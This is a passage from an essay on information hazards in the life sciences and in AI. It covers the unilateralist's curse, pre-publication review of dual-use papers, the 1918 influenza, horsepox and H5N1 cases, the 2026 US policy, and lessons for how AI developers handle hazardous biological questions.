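Confirming that an idea would work can be dangerous even if the answer contains no technical details. Suppose someone has fifty ideas for doing harm, only one of which would work, and cannot tell which. Trying them all might take years. A system that gave an accurate probability of success for each would let them rule out most of the ideas in an afternoon. This is a problem for Scientist AI, because the honest probabilities it gives are what such an attacker lacks. Refusing to answer does not always avoid the problem. Bostrom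 notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

The system provides a template when it gives a complete worked example or explains how an earlier group organised itself. The user gets a pattern to follow, including steps they would not have known to ask about.

### Assembling scattered facts

Alberts asked whether each piece of information in the milk paper was already available. That test could not account for Wein and Liu's contribution, which was to find the relevant pieces, decide which mattered and fit them together. If the combination had added nothing to the separate facts, there would have been little reason to publish it.

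Burglary is a simpler example of the same thing. A street directory gives a family's address, a holiday photograph shows that they are abroad, an old estate agent's listing has the floor plan, and a neighbour has mentioned online that the alarm is broken. Anyone could look up any of these facts, and a librarian who handed over one of them would have done nothing unusual, but a single page with all four would give a burglar a plan.

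Piecing information together can also uncover a real secret. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and all four had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

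Judging facts one at a time fails here because the danger comes from combining them. Twenty facts can form more than a million combinations, including 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A reviewer who clears each fact separately has checked only twenty of these.

How dangerous a fact is also depends on what the reader already knows. Lewis and colleagues compare this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown. The same answer may therefore be more dangerous to give to some users than others, and may become more dangerous as other facts are discovered. A chatbot sees only the questions it is asked, and the user may have learned the other facts from a textbook, a colleague or another chatbot.

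The puzzle comparison suggests that the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous, since the others are not much use without it. A developer who knew which piece that was could withhold it and answer freely about the rest, without refusing a great many students and doctors. But Lewis and colleagues point out that the hardest piece may be a broadly useful technique or a practical knack rather than an experimental result. Withholding the technique would hurt a lot of legitimate work, and identifying the hardest piece takes much the same expertise as solving the puzzle.

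A language model makes assembling facts much easier. Wein and Liu, both specialists, worked on their analysis for months or longer, whereas a chatbot can collect and order facts from many fields in one reply. Lewis and colleagues expect information to be particularly hazardous when it can substitute for a resource that an attacker lacks. Beginners often lack the ability to tell which of many public documents to believe. Researchers have begun to measure how much assembled facts help such people.

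### The unilateralist's curse

Four governments kept the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but their secrecy became useless once one magazine decided to publish it. Bostrom and colleagues call the general pattern the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people can act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement of whether acting would do good.

Suppose that releasing some piece of information would in fact do more harm than good. Each of *n* people who could release it judges the matter independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding that release is safe. One person holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

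1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 10%, one person alone releases the information 10% of the time. The chance that at least one person releases it rises to 41% with five people, 65% with ten, and 88% with twenty. The risk grows even though no individual is more careless or selfish, because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly mistaken.

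Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a slightly fuller model, in which each person's estimate of the step's value has a random error and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is as far below zero as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it positive. With four people, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about one half.

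Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool their evidence, require a higher estimated benefit before acting because they know others face the same choice, or defer to a vote or an institution. In one version of the model, someone facing the choice alongside three others should act only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero, while someone deciding alone could act on any positive estimate. Biologists tried deference in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different sources, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues think the journals' later agreement to screen papers for misuse may have helped in the same way.

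*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, disputes this argument by citing the 2016 paper's admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Dissidents who ignored their peers brought about much of what people now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They argue that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference, which has since weakened in science. That seems a fair answer for hazards that could kill very large numbers of people, where one bad release could outweigh many good ones. It is less convincing for ordinary research, where waiting for the majority would suppress a good deal of useful work.

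The same arithmetic applies to companies that offer answer-only systems. Each company decides which biological questions its system should answer, and an attacker needs only one system that gives the answer. Five equally capable systems from different developers might each wrongly answer ten of a hundred kinds of question that no public system should answer. If the developers' mistakes are independent, someone who tries all five systems can get answers to about 41 of the hundred. If one of the developers has released open weights, the answers its system wrongly gives remain available however careful the others become.

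AI developers do not err independently, however. They train on much the same text, hire from the same small pool of people, read the same research and often consult the same outside testers. If all five made exactly the same mistakes, only ten kinds of question would be open, the same as with a single developer. The real number is presumably between ten and the figure for fully independent errors. If the five shared a single judgement on half of the questions and judged the other half independently, about 25 of the hundred would be open.

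The objection is right about the formula, but it offers limited reassurance. Even if the errors overlap completely, the number of hazardous questions that at least one developer will answer can't fall below the number that the most permissive developer lets through, and developers vary considerably in how cautious they are. Shared errors are also harder to notice. If one company answers a question that four others refuse, the disagreement is a reason to look again, but if all five answer it, the mistake may last until someone uses the answer.

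## Review before publication: who decides and by what test

When several people could each release the same hazardous result, one remedy is to let an institution decide for all of them. In the life sciences, journals have mostly made this decision. Before publishing a manuscript, an editor can ask experts whether someone might misuse it. Editors do this voluntarily, under rules they largely wrote themselves.

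### Publish or classify

American policy presumes that scientists may publish. In 1985, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which lets scientists publish the results of basic research unless the government has classified the work. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes the choice as open publication or classification, with "nothing in between".

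Classification is rarely practical in biology. The government can classify a project at the start, when it can still choose who works on it and where they keep the data. It is much harder to keep work secret after graduate students at an ordinary university have done it, discussed it with colleagues and presented it at a conference.

A journal could still ask authors to leave details out, but American export law complicates this, as Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, explained to a National Academies committee. Information about the most closely regulated biological agents is exempt from export licensing if it comes from "fundamental research", and research counts as fundamental only if scientists publish it and share it broadly. If a journal cuts details, the authors may therefore need a licence to show them to a foreign colleague, even one working in the United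 States. Harris saw an advantage in this, because licensing would at least provide a legal process for deciding who should see the details.

### The editors' statement and the Fink report

In February 2003, two years after the mousepox paper and sixteen months after the anthrax letters, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed on a joint statement. They accepted that some information should not be published because terrorists might use it, "though we cannot capture it with lists or definitions". They also agreed that if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit to society, the authors should modify it or the journal should not publish it.

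The editors also promised to print enough detail for other scientists to repeat the experiments. These commitments conflict in the hardest cases, because the details that let a colleague repeat a dangerous experiment would help an attacker do the same. The statement left open how to settle the conflict. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found still no agreed guidelines on when to change a paper or refuse it.

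The Fink report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, appeared soon after the editors' statement and, unlike it, included a list. The committee, chaired by Gerald Fink, named seven kinds of "experiments of concern". Broadly, these would defeat a vaccine, make a microbe resist treatment, make it more harmful or more contagious, let it infect new species, help it escape detection, or turn it into a weapon. Researchers planning such an experiment would submit it to a safety committee at their institution before starting.

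The committee wanted early review because results often spread before an editor sees them, a point critics of publication controls also make. It still supported review at publication as a further layer of protection, since publication spreads results most widely. It thought scientists should run this later review themselves, without formal government regulation.

### The questions reviewers ask

NSABB turned these principles into a test in 2007. It first defined research as "of concern" only if, on current understanding, people can reasonably expect that someone could directly misapply it to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Harris objected that this definition leaves out accidents, which can cause the same harm.

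NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* then takes the reviewer through a series of questions. The first ones are about risk:

- How new is the information?
- Could someone misuse it as it stands, or only together with other information, and is that other information available?
- How much skill and equipment would misuse take?
- Do countermeasures exist?
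- How soon might the misuse happen?

The reviewer also considers whether the public might misunderstand the paper or the press sensationalise it. If there is no risk, the review ends. Otherwise the reviewer asks who would benefit from the information and how soon, and then weighs the benefits against the risks.

A reviewer can recommend publishing a paper in full, changing its content, delaying it until some condition is met, limiting who receives it, or withholding it. For the table of failed bicycle locks described earlier, the engineer might print which locks failed but leave out how, wait until the manufacturers had fixed them, or send the full table only to the manufacturers. NSABB noted, however, that most scientific journals cannot consider limiting distribution. It also wanted any restriction to be "the rare exception rather than the rule".

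The test does not specify how to do the weighing. In a standard risk assessment,

expected harm from publishing = increase in the chance of misuse × damage if misuse happens.

Suppose misuse of a paper would kill a million people. If publication raises the chance of this by one in a billion, the expected toll is a thousandth of a death, but if it raises the chance by one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 100 deaths. A paper likely to save ten lives would do far more good than harm under the first estimate and far more harm than good under the second. Reviewers usually have no data to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

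Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, describes the reviewers' task as estimating how likely it is that someone will use a finding to build a capability, when the person, the time and the capability are all unspecified. When reviewers cannot estimate this, they tend to fall back on their starting presumption. Rappert found that they usually expect someone to demonstrate a paper's risks but take its benefits for granted, which favours publication.

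A journal could reverse the presumption in favor of publishing. Springer's policy page, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, requires the benefit of publishing directly misusable information to outweigh any risk. But it also says that Springer declines a paper when the risk outweighs the benefit, so it is unclear what happens when nobody can tell which is greater.

### How rarely review changes anything

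Journals and funders have found very little to object to. Rappert collected several of their figures, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the relevant journals, later gave the National Academies another figure.

| Reviewer | What it screened | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, after the 2003 statement | a sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 went to extra biosecurity review | Rappert |
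| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 flagged as dual-use, none refused for that reason | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | grant applications | 2 flagged, both turned down on scientific merit | Rappert |
| ASM journals, yearly figures given in 2017 | manuscripts sent to nine journals | 0.04% mentioned an agent of concern, 0% refused solely over dual use | National Academies |

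The Nature group flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the microbiology journals sent about one in 5,300 for extra review. The government referred six manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) between 2005 and 2012.

Rappert concluded that, since 2003, no formal civilian review appeared to have found that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits. Harris knew of two refusals by journals, both after editors and authors failed to agree on removing sensitive details. One of those papers then appeared elsewhere, so even on Harris's count, refusal had kept at most one paper out of print in over a decade, as far as anyone knew. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputed papers, on 1918 influenza, bird flu and horsepox, among those that reviewers eventually cleared.

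These figures may mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that reviewers fail to recognise them. The National Academies reported that some experts hold each view, and that nobody collects the cross-journal data that might settle the question.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers are missing dual-use concerns. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. In a 2011 survey cited by Harris, nearly three quarters of editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity, but only 11 of 127 had ever done so.

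Counting refusals also misses some of what review achieves. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or alter details. Some scientists make changes without being asked. In a 2007 survey of members of a large American scientific association, described by Rappert, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those surveyed responded, though, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to do so.

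Review sometimes changes what is published, but there is little sign that it keeps much out. This is unsurprising because, as Harris pointed out, everyone in the system has a reason to approve. Researchers need publications, and university committee members may hesitate to obstruct a colleague who could later review their own work. Editors value openness, and funders are reluctant to restrict research they chose to pay for. Harris counted NSABB among those with a reason to approve, because NIH funds and staffs it and also sponsors much of the research in question.

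### The 1918 influenza virus, 2005

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 40 to 50 million people. In 2005, researchers reconstructed the virus and submitted a paper on it to *Science*, and a second paper described some of the virus's genes. The researchers hoped to learn what had made the virus so lethal. American health officials said the work could also help scientists spot dangerous changes in bird flu, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1*.

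*Science* recognised during peer review that people might question publication. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the journal consulted the heads of three federal health bodies, who all thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that NSABB examine the work. The newly formed board received the papers in September and unanimously endorsed publication, but recommended that the authors say more about the public health benefits.

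The paper appeared in *Science* on 7 October, without the text changes NSABB had recommended. In an accompanying editorial, Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the public could take reassurance from the process because government agencies, scientists and the journal had all taken part in the decision.

Donald Kennedy, the journal's editor-in-chief, later wrote in an editorial called "Better Never Than Late" that editors should listen to officials, but that officials cannot block a paper merely because they consider it sensitive. Under NSDD-189, the government should classify a paper if it was too dangerous to publish. Kennedy would have published the paper regardless of NSABB's decision, and he suggested that the board write general principles instead of ruling on individual papers.

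Kennedy was probably right about the law, but classification was hardly realistic by September 2005, because the research was finished and many people knew about it. Rappert notes that the two papers followed a long line of funded and published work, so anyone who objected to rebuilding the virus could have said so years earlier. NSABB could consider only whether to print the results. Its answer may well have been correct, but its review did not change what readers could learn from the paper.

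### Horsepox, 2018

David Evans, a microbiologist at the University of Alberta, led a team that rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. They had succeeded by the summer of 2016, and *PLOS One* published their paper in January 2018. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox decades earlier, and the known remaining samples are in two official repositories. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier for someone to bring smallpox back.

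The publisher, PLOS, sent the manuscript to its dual-use committee, which included its own editors and outside experts. The committee unanimously supported publication. It reasoned that the team had used known methods and provided no new information that would specifically enable someone to make smallpox, and that the work might lead to better vaccines.

Evans defended the horsepox work similarly in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, saying that many scientists could have done it and "they don't need blueprints". Canadian government advisers had also approved the project, and a companion study showed that the resulting vaccine protected mice.

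Evans's argument has some merit, because only a skilled team with a good laboratory could use the paper to repeat the work, and such a team might succeed without it. But even experts benefit from knowing that an approach works, and the paper itself warned of "important implications for public health and biosecurity".

Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) made the sharpest criticism, calling the committee's statement "woefully insufficient". Because the team had solved several problems specific to this family of viruses, the critics thought it had contributed new knowledge even if each technique was familiar. The same dispute had arisen over the milk-supply paper, whose defenders also argued that its contents were already public. Under NSABB's test, publishing a finding adds little risk if the finding itself is already known,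 but a new finding is more dangerous if it connects pieces that are already known, because an attacker can readily find the rest.

The claimed benefit was also open to doubt. *Pandora Report* pointed out that the United States already stockpiled a safer smallpox vaccine and had recently signed a contract worth up to $532 million to buy more. KPBS (2018) reported that the work's sponsor, Seth Lederman, would not have been interested in making the virus from scratch if a natural sample had been available for vaccine research. Such a sample was available at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Evans had traced it in 2014.

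That is a serious weakness in the case for the experiment, but it came up too late to affect the most important decision. The virus already existed when the PLOS committee met, so rejecting the paper could have withheld the details but not undone the demonstration. Asking in 2014 whether a natural sample would do might have shown that the project was unnecessary.

Other journals had already turned the horsepox paper down, at least partly over biosecurity. Gregory Lewis, lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, asked in *Horsepox synthesis* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2018) whether the case was an instance of the unilateralist's curse, in which one willing scientist out of a hundred is enough to do the harm. The same reasoning applies to journals, because authors can submit to one after another and need only one to accept, even after several careful refusals.

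The government had no say either. American rules then covered fifteen listed agents and seven types of experiment, at institutions that took federal money for life-science research. *Pandora Report* confirms that the horsepox work fell outside them. A few months before the paper appeared, the National Academies warned that such a list misses some biosecurity concerns, according to Chemistry World's *Regulations may overlook studies of concern and needlessly hamper other work*.

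### The American rules since July 2026

The US policy of July 2026, which replaced the 2024 policy, no longer depends on a list of organisms. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move to a risk-based approach centred on the potential consequences of research. The ban on federal funding now covers work with any biological agent if the work is capable of serious harm to society and aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes.

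The outcomes closely resemble the Fink report's experiments of concern, so the government has dropped one list and kept another. The policy adds recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, so a federal agency would have to consider at the proposal stage whether a project like the 1918 reconstruction was eligible for funding. A privately funded project in another country, like the horsepox work, could still avoid this review. According to the policy, stopping all such research, including work without federal money, would take further legislation.

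An information hazard can count towards the second condition. Earlier American policies also covered research that could provide information for someone to misapply, but only for agents on a list. The new policy considers this hazard for any biological agent. Research must still meet the first condition. A mathematical model of an attack on the food supply would not, even if an attacker might find it useful, because it involves no work with a biological agent.

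The investigator makes the first judgement and must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones. A project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The mousepox researchers had thought a lethal virus unlikely, so under this definition they might honestly have declared no concern. They would have had to stop and report the result, but only after seeing it.

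The institution and the funding agency check the investigator's declaration. As a further check, the independent review body may audit no more than 25% of negative declarations each year, and the policy sets no minimum. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, which addresses one of Harris's complaints. The body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, and those reports could supply some of the data that nobody has yet collected.

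Publication remains largely up to the journals, which "should consider" review procedures. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and the project's review status when they submit a paper. The plan for managing a project's risks can include telling the journal about the work before submission, which would give an editor more time than *Science* had in 2005. But the United States Government states that it does not intend the policy to impede publication.

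The exemption for most purely computational research covers using software to design new forms of biological agents, as long as nobody plans to make them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

This boundary is sensible for preventing accidents, because a design on a screen cannot infect anyone, but it handles information hazards poorly, because the design is itself the hazardous information. The policy also does not cover a chatbot's answers, however dangerous, because they too are only information.

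It is still unclear how strictly agencies will apply all this. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Counted from the date of the policy, those deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November. NIH does not appear to have issued its guidance by early December, and under the July notice, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until it does. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a separate draft policy published in August, concerns laboratory safety and does not supply that guidance.

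The guidance matters more now because the new definitions are broad. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund.

### Late review and fixed lists in AI

A developer that first examines a model's biological knowledge shortly before launch is in much the same position as *Science* in September 2005. The model already has the knowledge, the developer has spent the money, and customers may be waiting. The developer can still refuse to release the model, but it is under pressure to make a small change and issue a reassuring statement instead. For biology, the Fink committee proposed reviewing projects before they began. The equivalent for AI is to decide before training what a model should learn about hazardous subjects and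 which test results would stop its release.

The lesson applies less to individual answers, where a late check can still work. By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, colleagues and conference audiences may already know what is in it. No one has seen a model's answer before it reaches a final filter, so blocking it there can keep it from everyone. The filter cannot, however, take back what the system told the user earlier in the conversation.

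A fixed list of forbidden topics is likely to fail in AI much as it did in biology. A filter that looked for the names of dangerous organisms would block a history student's question about how plague spread through medieval Europe. It would also let through a hazardous question about an unlisted organism, just as the American rules did not cover horsepox. A name also seems to be weak evidence of danger, since a few of the manuscripts sent to the microbiology journals mentioned listed agents and the journals rejected none solely on dual-use grounds.

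Lists are easy to apply, and two reviewers using the same list will usually agree, whereas reviewers who must predict consequences may not. Regulators lose these advantages when they give up a list, as the complaints about vague wording in the 2026 policy show. The loss is greater for a chatbot, which must respond within seconds and without a committee's review. A developer can reasonably use a list to sort questions quickly, as long as a question that matches nothing on it still gets some assessment of what the answer would let a person do. That assessment matters more as models improve, because a model that can propose new ideas in biology may also propose hazards that no list yet includes.

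## Redaction: publishing a result without its dangerous details

Instead of printing a paper in full or refusing it, reviewers can ask for redaction, which means publishing the result without its most hazardous details. A redacted version of the bicycle-lock study would contain only a list of the locks that failed.

This compromise works only under three conditions:

- The dangerous details can be separated from the useful ones. Cyclists choosing a lock need only the names of those that failed.
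- The details are not already out. Leaving out the method achieves little if it is in an online video or any locksmith could guess it.
- People who need the details can still get them. A manufacturer cannot fix a lock without knowing how it fails.

NSABB, the US biosecurity advisory board, first recommended redaction in 2011, for two papers on bird flu. Within four months, all three conditions were in dispute and the board had reversed its advice.

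### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 type of bird flu rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites the virologist Peter Palese, who thought this figure too high because mild cases went uncounted, and other researchers who defended it. Even a much lower death rate would be disastrous if the virus began to spread easily from person to person.

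Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that a panel NIH convened in 2006 called for experiments on how H5N1 bird flu might adapt to spread between mammals, and NIH later funded some. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals this way.

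The experiments matched at least two of the seven kinds that the Fink report said needed close scrutiny. Yet Robert Webster, a member of the 2006 panel, recalled that it had paid close attention to laboratory safety while dual-use concerns "didn't really surface". Those concerns arose in September 2011, when Fouchier described the results in ominous terms at a conference in Malta. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who took their concerns to the health department. The department then asked NSABB for advice. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, gives an insider's account in *H5N1* (2014).

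The first eight members received the manuscripts by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review. The board then spent more than five weeks on the question, including over 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November it decided to advise the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced this advice on 20 December.

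The board was unanimous. Its members judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication, according to their explanation, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted to warn governments that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, so that governments could prepare, without teaching anyone how to make one. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board also worried about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work, though this was a secondary concern at first.

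Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had been uncomfortable with redaction and thought it was a slippery slope. The data changed his mind because the experiments looked too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, stressed that nobody could take the details back once a journal had printed them.

### The case against cutting the papers

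Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said the proposal was "universally panned". Both the researchers and the people who would not get the data disliked it. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research to allow time for debate, but they defended its safety and importance. The pause lasted a year.

Many flu researchers wanted the details that NSABB wanted to remove. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could compare viruses from sick poultry with the changes seen in the experiments, and warn others if a wild strain seemed to be developing similar changes. With only the conclusion, they would know there was a danger but not which changes to look for. The dangerous parts of the papers were fairly easy to separate from the parts useful to a health minister deciding whether to buy vaccine, but they were much the same parts that a surveillance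 laboratory needed.

The critics also doubted that redaction would hide anything. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, quotes Fouchier and two colleagues as saying that people with bad intentions did not need their manuscript, because the methods for making similar viruses were already widely published. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 participants read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Some observed that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new.

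Casadevall had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. When the methods are familiar, a specialist can work out the redacted details, but less skilled readers can also follow a complete recipe. Both sides could be right about the experiments and still disagree, because they had different attackers in mind.

Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, objected that flu researchers' access to the full details was essential for public health. Bruce Alberts, who had defended the milk-supply paper and was now editor of *Science*, made a similar argument. Both journals agreed to consider publishing without certain data, but only if the researchers and health officials who needed the data could get it some other way.

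### Why nobody built a channel for the details

The American government had promised in its December announcement to create a channel for sharing the redacted details. It never produced one for these papers, partly because nobody could settle how it would run. The participants in Geneva asked who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, how to send the details securely, and whether laboratories around the world would keep them confidential. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for the two papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the findings.

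There were also legal obstacles. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told NSABB that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out setting up a system quickly. American policy offered little help because it allowed only open publication or classification, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* considers classification unfeasible for these papers.

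The hardest problem was political. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed on a framework under which countries where flu viruses circulated would send samples abroad and share in the benefits of the research. If an American committee then kept the results from those countries, they might reasonably stop sending samples. Ehrlich records that other countries did fear such a precedent, because they had supplied the viruses the researchers used. To officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redaction sounded like a refusal to share.

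Some of this was avoidable. In 2007 NSABB had recommended developing ways to restrict publication, but the government largely ignored it, so officials had to invent an international system during a public row. The Geneva group accepted that such a system might be useful in future, and schemes for sharing other sensitive data came later. But preparing earlier would not have settled who decides which countries can be trusted.

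### The vote of March 2012

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers to clarify the benefits, the safety precautions and some of the findings. They made clear, for example, that the modified viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood from the first drafts. NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the new versions. The board also heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature and received a classified security briefing.

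The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification. Members on both sides of that vote considered Kawaoka's virus less of a threat because it was a hybrid that caused milder disease. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

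| Point in dispute | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the information? | Probably not, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly harmful and able to spread through the air | Yes, because Fouchier's virus appeared to spread and to be as harmful as the original |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve surveillance, risk assessment and vaccine planning | Not soon, because surveillance was poorly equipped and wild viruses might evolve differently |
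| What would withholding it cost? | It could damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning relies on | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of sharing were unlikely to arrive fully in the near term |

The majority also advised that Fouchier's paper should not include any additional information that would enable someone to make a virus that was both highly harmful and able to spread through the air between mammals. NIH and the health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April.

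The reversal is weaker evidence against redaction than it looks. Scientific American reports that by the time members voted, they understood that redaction was effectively no longer an option, so they had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. Keim also said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous Fouchier's virus might be. Some members may have changed their minds about the danger, while others lost the option they wanted, and the vote does not show how many were in each group.

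NSABB later wrote that such decisions rest on "informed but subjective judgments". Secrecy made those judgments harder to defend. Ehrlich recalls that board members had promised confidentiality, so they could not reply when people who had never read the manuscripts criticised the board or when some leaks misreported its discussions.

### Was the second review fair?

Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained about the meeting in a letter that soon leaked. The letter accused NIH officials of planning a "one-sided" agenda that led to the result they got, according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. Osterholm thought the officials had cared more about getting the government out of a difficulty than about weighing risks and benefits, but did not allege a sinister motive.

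In the letter, Osterholm complained that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, and stood to gain or lose from its decision. He said nobody controlling bird flu on the front line in affected countries had tested the claim that the data would help there. Experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him the data would change little without major new resources. He called the security briefing "useless" and said it ignored the risk of careless scientists repeating the work in unsafe laboratories. He added that Fouchier had revealed a result at the meeting that was not in the manuscript, so the board would soon face the same problem again.

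Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, rejected the charge, saying the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its verdict on the original ones (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She said NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from Osterholm. She added that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance and control, and that other members had called the security briefing thorough.

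Patterson's letter deals well with procedure and makes a deliberate plan to rig the vote look unlikely, but it is less convincing about independence. Patterson answered that NSABB's members were themselves experts chosen for their impartiality. However, the members still relied on flu researchers for much of what they heard, and NIH had paid for the experiments and ran the board. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted thinking about the risk of voting against a funder, but voted by conscience. The setting favoured publication whether or not officials slanted the agenda.

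### The Dutch export licence

NSABB could only advise, but the Dutch government had legal power over Fouchier's paper. A 2009 EU regulation requires a permit to export listed goods and technology with both civil and military uses, including technical information sent by email. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), the Dutch health minister told parliament on 7 March 2012 that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU would need such a permit. No European government had applied the rule to a scientific manuscript before.

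Fouchier at first planned to submit the paper without a permit. The maximum penalty for doing so was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the permit on 27 April, citing the freedom to publish, health, safety and the American decision. ESV (2015), a letter from European virologists, notes that *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, while Fouchier's did not appear in *Science* until 22 June.

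The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the requirement itself. The regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem rejected both claims. It found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that it contained something new. It also held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic.

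That reasoning exposed a tension in the case for full publication. Researchers had told security critics that the methods were already known, yet a leading journal wanted the paper because it was new. They had also described the work in court as basic science and elsewhere as a way to prevent a pandemic. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity scholar, called this "not so coherent" in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The claims about novelty can be reconciled, since a paper may combine known methods to reach a new result. But an export rule or a redaction would then target the new part.

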